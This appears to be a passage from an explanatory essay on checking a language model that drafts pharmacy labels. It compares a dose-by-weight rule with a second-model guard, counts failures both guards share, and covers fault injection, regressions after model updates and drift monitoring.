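| Guard | Correct verdicts | Wrong drafts it let through, of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language model | 98.2% | 120 | 24 |
| Weight rule | 95.9% | 30 | 300 |

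Using the weight rule as the guard leads to 90 fewer joint failures a month than using the second model. The rule also flags 366 more drafts, which take 1,098 minutes at three minutes each. That is about 12 minutes for each extra error caught, and the team was willing to spend 500 minutes per error. The second model has a higher share of correct verdicts, but 7,800 of the 8,000 drafts are sound, so that share mostly reflects how rarely a guard raises false alarms.

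Only 20 wrong drafts get past both the rule and the second model. Adding the model to the rule catches 10 more errors but raises 20 more false alarms, which adds 90 minutes of retyping. The team therefore uses both, and a pharmacist retypes any draft that either one rejects, which comes to 500 drafts and 1,500 minutes a month.

The team routes changing doses to the pharmacists, who type them without seeing a draft. Typing takes four minutes per dose, or 8,000 minutes in total, and leaves 20 errors. Checking the model's drafts would take three minutes per dose, but the pharmacists would miss half of the 200 errors in them. Typing prevents 80 more errors than checking would and takes 2,000 more minutes, or 25 extra minutes for each additional error prevented.

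For tablets, the team considers a vote among three language models, which would take no pharmacist time. But in 110 of the 180 wrong drafts, at least one of the other two models makes the same mistake, so the majority is wrong too. The other two also outvote the drafting model 10 times when it is right, which brings the errors left after a vote to 120.

Using the second model as a guard works better. It gives each tablet draft a suspicion score, and a pharmacist spends two minutes checking any draft whose score reaches a threshold the team chooses.

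| Drafts checked | Errors among them | Error rate in the drafts added at this step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 30% | 600 minutes |
| 900 | 120 | 5% | 1,800 minutes |
| 3,000 | 140 | 1% | 6,000 minutes |

Since the team would spend up to 100 minutes to prevent an error, a two-minute check is worthwhile only where more than 2% of drafts are wrong. The team therefore checks 900 drafts and leaves 60 errors uncaught. The checks take 1,800 minutes, and the pharmacists have 2,500 left after the other two types. If they had only 1,000, the team would have to raise the 2% threshold and skip some worthwhile checks.

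The whole design reduces 580 wrong labels a month to 100 and uses 11,300 of the 12,000 minutes. If the second model were the only guard on children's liquids, 200 would remain. Both totals assume that the pharmacists correct every error in the drafts they check. If they missed a tenth of the 300 errors that the guards flag, 30 more would reach patients.

### How can a team count failures that are rare?

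On tablets, the remaining 60 errors amount to one label in 1,500. By definition, no part of the system has detected them, so the team needs another way to count them.

The test that needs the fewest resources is to plant errors and count how many are caught. US hospitals do this each year with a test run by the Leapfrog Group, in which staff enter unsafe orders for 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the hospital's live system and record which ones trigger a warning. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug-safety rules. With every alert switched on, the product caught 94% of the unsafe orders. Hospitals that had installed it caught an average of 65.7% in 2018, with a range of 24% to 100%. The product caught all the excessive doses, and the hospitals caught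 about 80% of them.

Some of the gap may be deliberate, since hospitals switch off alerts that annoy doctors and the score counts only unsafe orders caught. The brand of health-record software explained almost none of the variation, so Co and colleagues attribute it mainly to how each hospital configured the rules. Their data are several years old, but they are a good reason to test a guard as installed rather than rely on the maker's figures. Leapfrog also gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders so nobody can tune a system to the test. Planted errors may still be easier to catch than real ones, as they were for checker S.

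*Fault injection* means breaking one part on purpose to see whether the other parts detect the fault. The team might blank the weight field, load last year's drug database, or feed the model another patient's prescription. This is a good way to find a common cause of failure. If the drafting model and both guards receive the wrong patient's prescription and weight, the model may draft a label that suits that patient, and both guards may pass it. The method shows what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault occurs, and it does not test faults that nobody thought to inject.

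A team can also replay past incidents. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, research pharmacists re-entered each faulty order that a hospital's ordering software had helped to cause. They used a test version of the system as it stood five years after installation, to see whether it would now prevent the error or warn the prescriber. But incident records contain only errors that somebody caught, so a replay usually makes the system look safer than it is.

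The least biased method is an unassisted review of a random sample. A pharmacist types the directions from the doctor's text without seeing the draft or the guards' verdicts, and the team compares them with the label that went out. But this takes a lot of work to find few errors. The pharmacy's 700 spare minutes a month are enough for 350 tablet labels, and a full year's sample of 4,200 labels would be expected to contain only about three errors.

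The pharmacist also makes mistakes. If she gets 1% of labels wrong, she will disagree with about 42 of those 4,200 labels because of her own errors, so a colleague has to settle each disagreement. This process misses any label on which she and the system make the same mistake. The team can sample more heavily from labels with unusual wording and adjust the count for this, but one error among the lightly sampled labels will change the estimate a lot.

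Two guards can provide a rough estimate without anyone knowing the correct answers. On children's liquids, the rule catches 170 errors, the second model catches 80, and 70 of these are the same errors. If the guards' misses were independent, the second model would catch the same share of all errors as it does of the rule's 170. The total would then be

170 × 80 / 70 ≈ 194,

which is close to the true 200. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if the guards tend to miss the same errors, so it can't by itself show that joint failures are rare.

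### Why does an update require a new test?

These counts all apply to one version of the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate version can make a team perform worse. Online workers used an AI that was right 80% of the time to help them judge whether objects were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The AI always failed on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to distrust it.

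Halfway through, some workers received a version that was right 85% of the time but failed on different objects. They earned less than they would have with the old version until they learned where the new one failed, because each wrong answer they trusted cost them 16 cents, four times what a right one earned. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the old AI averaged 3.2 cents per object (0.80 × 4). If all of the new version's errors fell on objects where she still trusted it, she would average 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

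Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They also propose training the new version with a penalty for new errors. In their tests, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy suffered.

Language models also lose some correct answers when their makers update them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks that the old versions had solved. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports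 that a commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, was better overall than version 3.1 at judging search results, but got 5.7% of the judgements wrong that version 3.1 had got right.

A team would benefit from knowing in advance which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three examples they describe in detail, because the old model gets some cases wrong that the new one has learned to handle. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that an update can break answers the old model was confident about, so low confidence is not a dependable warning either.

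Suppose the pharmacy's supplier releases a new drafting model that makes 120 errors a month on children's liquids instead of 200. Of these, 80 are errors the old model also made and 40 are new. The new model sometimes reads a daily total as a single dose. The resulting dose is often within the weight rule's range, and the second model tends to misread the same phrases. The guards let through 15 of the old errors and 30 of the new ones, so 45 wrong labels reach children each month instead of 20, although the drafting model's error rate has fallen by 40%. A compatibility score would hardly show the problem, because the new model keeps 99.5% of the old one's correct drafts.

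The workload can change as well. If the new version writes "half a teaspoon" where the old one wrote "2.5 mL", the weight rule may reject the draft because it can't read the dose. If false alarms rise from 320 to 1,200, the pharmacists will need 3,825 minutes for children's liquids but have only 2,200.

The team can find both problems before the release by running the old and new versions on the same prescriptions. When two drafts mean the same thing, both are right or both are wrong, so any change in the number of errors comes from drafts that differ in meaning. In this example, 160 drafts were either corrected or newly broken, far fewer than 8,000. Running the guards on all the new drafts reveals the extra false alarms and takes only computing time.

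Changed wording is a problem with the interface between the parts. Zheng and colleagues recommend describing what each learned part's output means, including its units and how it reports uncertainty, and updating the description's version number whenever the model changes. The pharmacy's description would require millilitres, and a simple program could reject a new version of the model that used teaspoons. Their proposal is a research agenda, so it has no results from practical use yet.

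Pharmacists also need to know what an update changed, because people tend to assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected an agent that played a simple grid game, then judged whether the updated agent was better. They judged more accurately when they saw both versions in the situation where their scores differed most. The pharmacy could show its staff a few of the labels that changed most. However, a grid game is very different from pharmacy work, and the largest changes may not be the most common ones.

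### What should a team watch between tests?

For most labels, nobody works out the correct directions a second time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, describes the usual substitute, which is to watch for changes in a model's inputs and outputs. Changes in the inputs are called *data drift*, and changes in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers are called *concept drift*.

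Data drift can overload the pharmacy even if every part works as well as before. If winter coughs raise the number of children's liquids from 8,000 to 12,000, the guards will flag about 750 drafts instead of 500. The pharmacists will need 2,250 minutes for them but have only 2,200. A weekly count of each type of prescription would give the team some warning.

Concept drift is harder to detect. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the concentration of a syrup, so that 5 mL now contains twice as much of the drug. Doctors' text and the model's drafts may look the same as before, so a monitor that tracks only inputs and outputs may miss the change. If the drug database is out of date, the weight rule will also accept the double dose. The team could find the problem through a random review if the pharmacist knows about the new syrup.

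The pharmacy can also track how often each guard rejects a draft and how often the pharmacist then finds an error. A sudden drop in rejections may mean the model has improved or the guard has stopped working. The pharmacy can plant a few errors to find out which.

### How does this compare with a published framework?

*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021) offers diagrams that show how learned and hand-engineered parts connect, and applies them to two cases. The diagrams help engineers describe a design to each other, but they don't measure how well the design works.

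*Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains*, a master's thesis (Sigloch, 2025), divides a project into five phases, from planning to improvement after release. To choose between written rules and learned parts, a team compares each task with a list of strengths for each approach. The team uses written rules for tasks with clear rules, exact answers and a need for explanation, and learned parts for tasks with ambiguous language or patterns that are hard to describe. If more than three items from both lists apply, the team considers a combination, in which rules prepare the model's input, check its output or work alongside it.

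These modern lists resemble Fitts's. They would lead the pharmacy to reasonable candidates, such as a language model for reading directions and a rule for checking doses by weight. But they compare what the parts do well, not which errors they share, so the team couldn't use them to find out how many wrong doses the rule lets through. The thesis recommends testing each part alone and then testing the handovers between them, and a team could also count joint failures at that second stage.

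Sigloch validated the framework by building one application, which helps an expert write damage reports on medical devices. The expert who tested it had also helped to define its requirements. According to the abstract, the system detected over 83% of invented content, but that figure is for the best of three checkers, which looks for wrong numbers, dates and identifiers. The other two, which check phrases and whole statements, detected 76% and 72%. The thesis gives these results separately, so the share that gets past all three is unknown. Assuming they all examined the same errors, about 1% would get through if they failed independently, and up to 17% if the other two missed everything the best one missed.

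The time savings also depend on the human check. With the system, the expert's total time for a report fell from ten hours to seven, not counting training, but the final review took two hours instead of one. The thesis does not measure how many of the remaining errors the expert found during that review.
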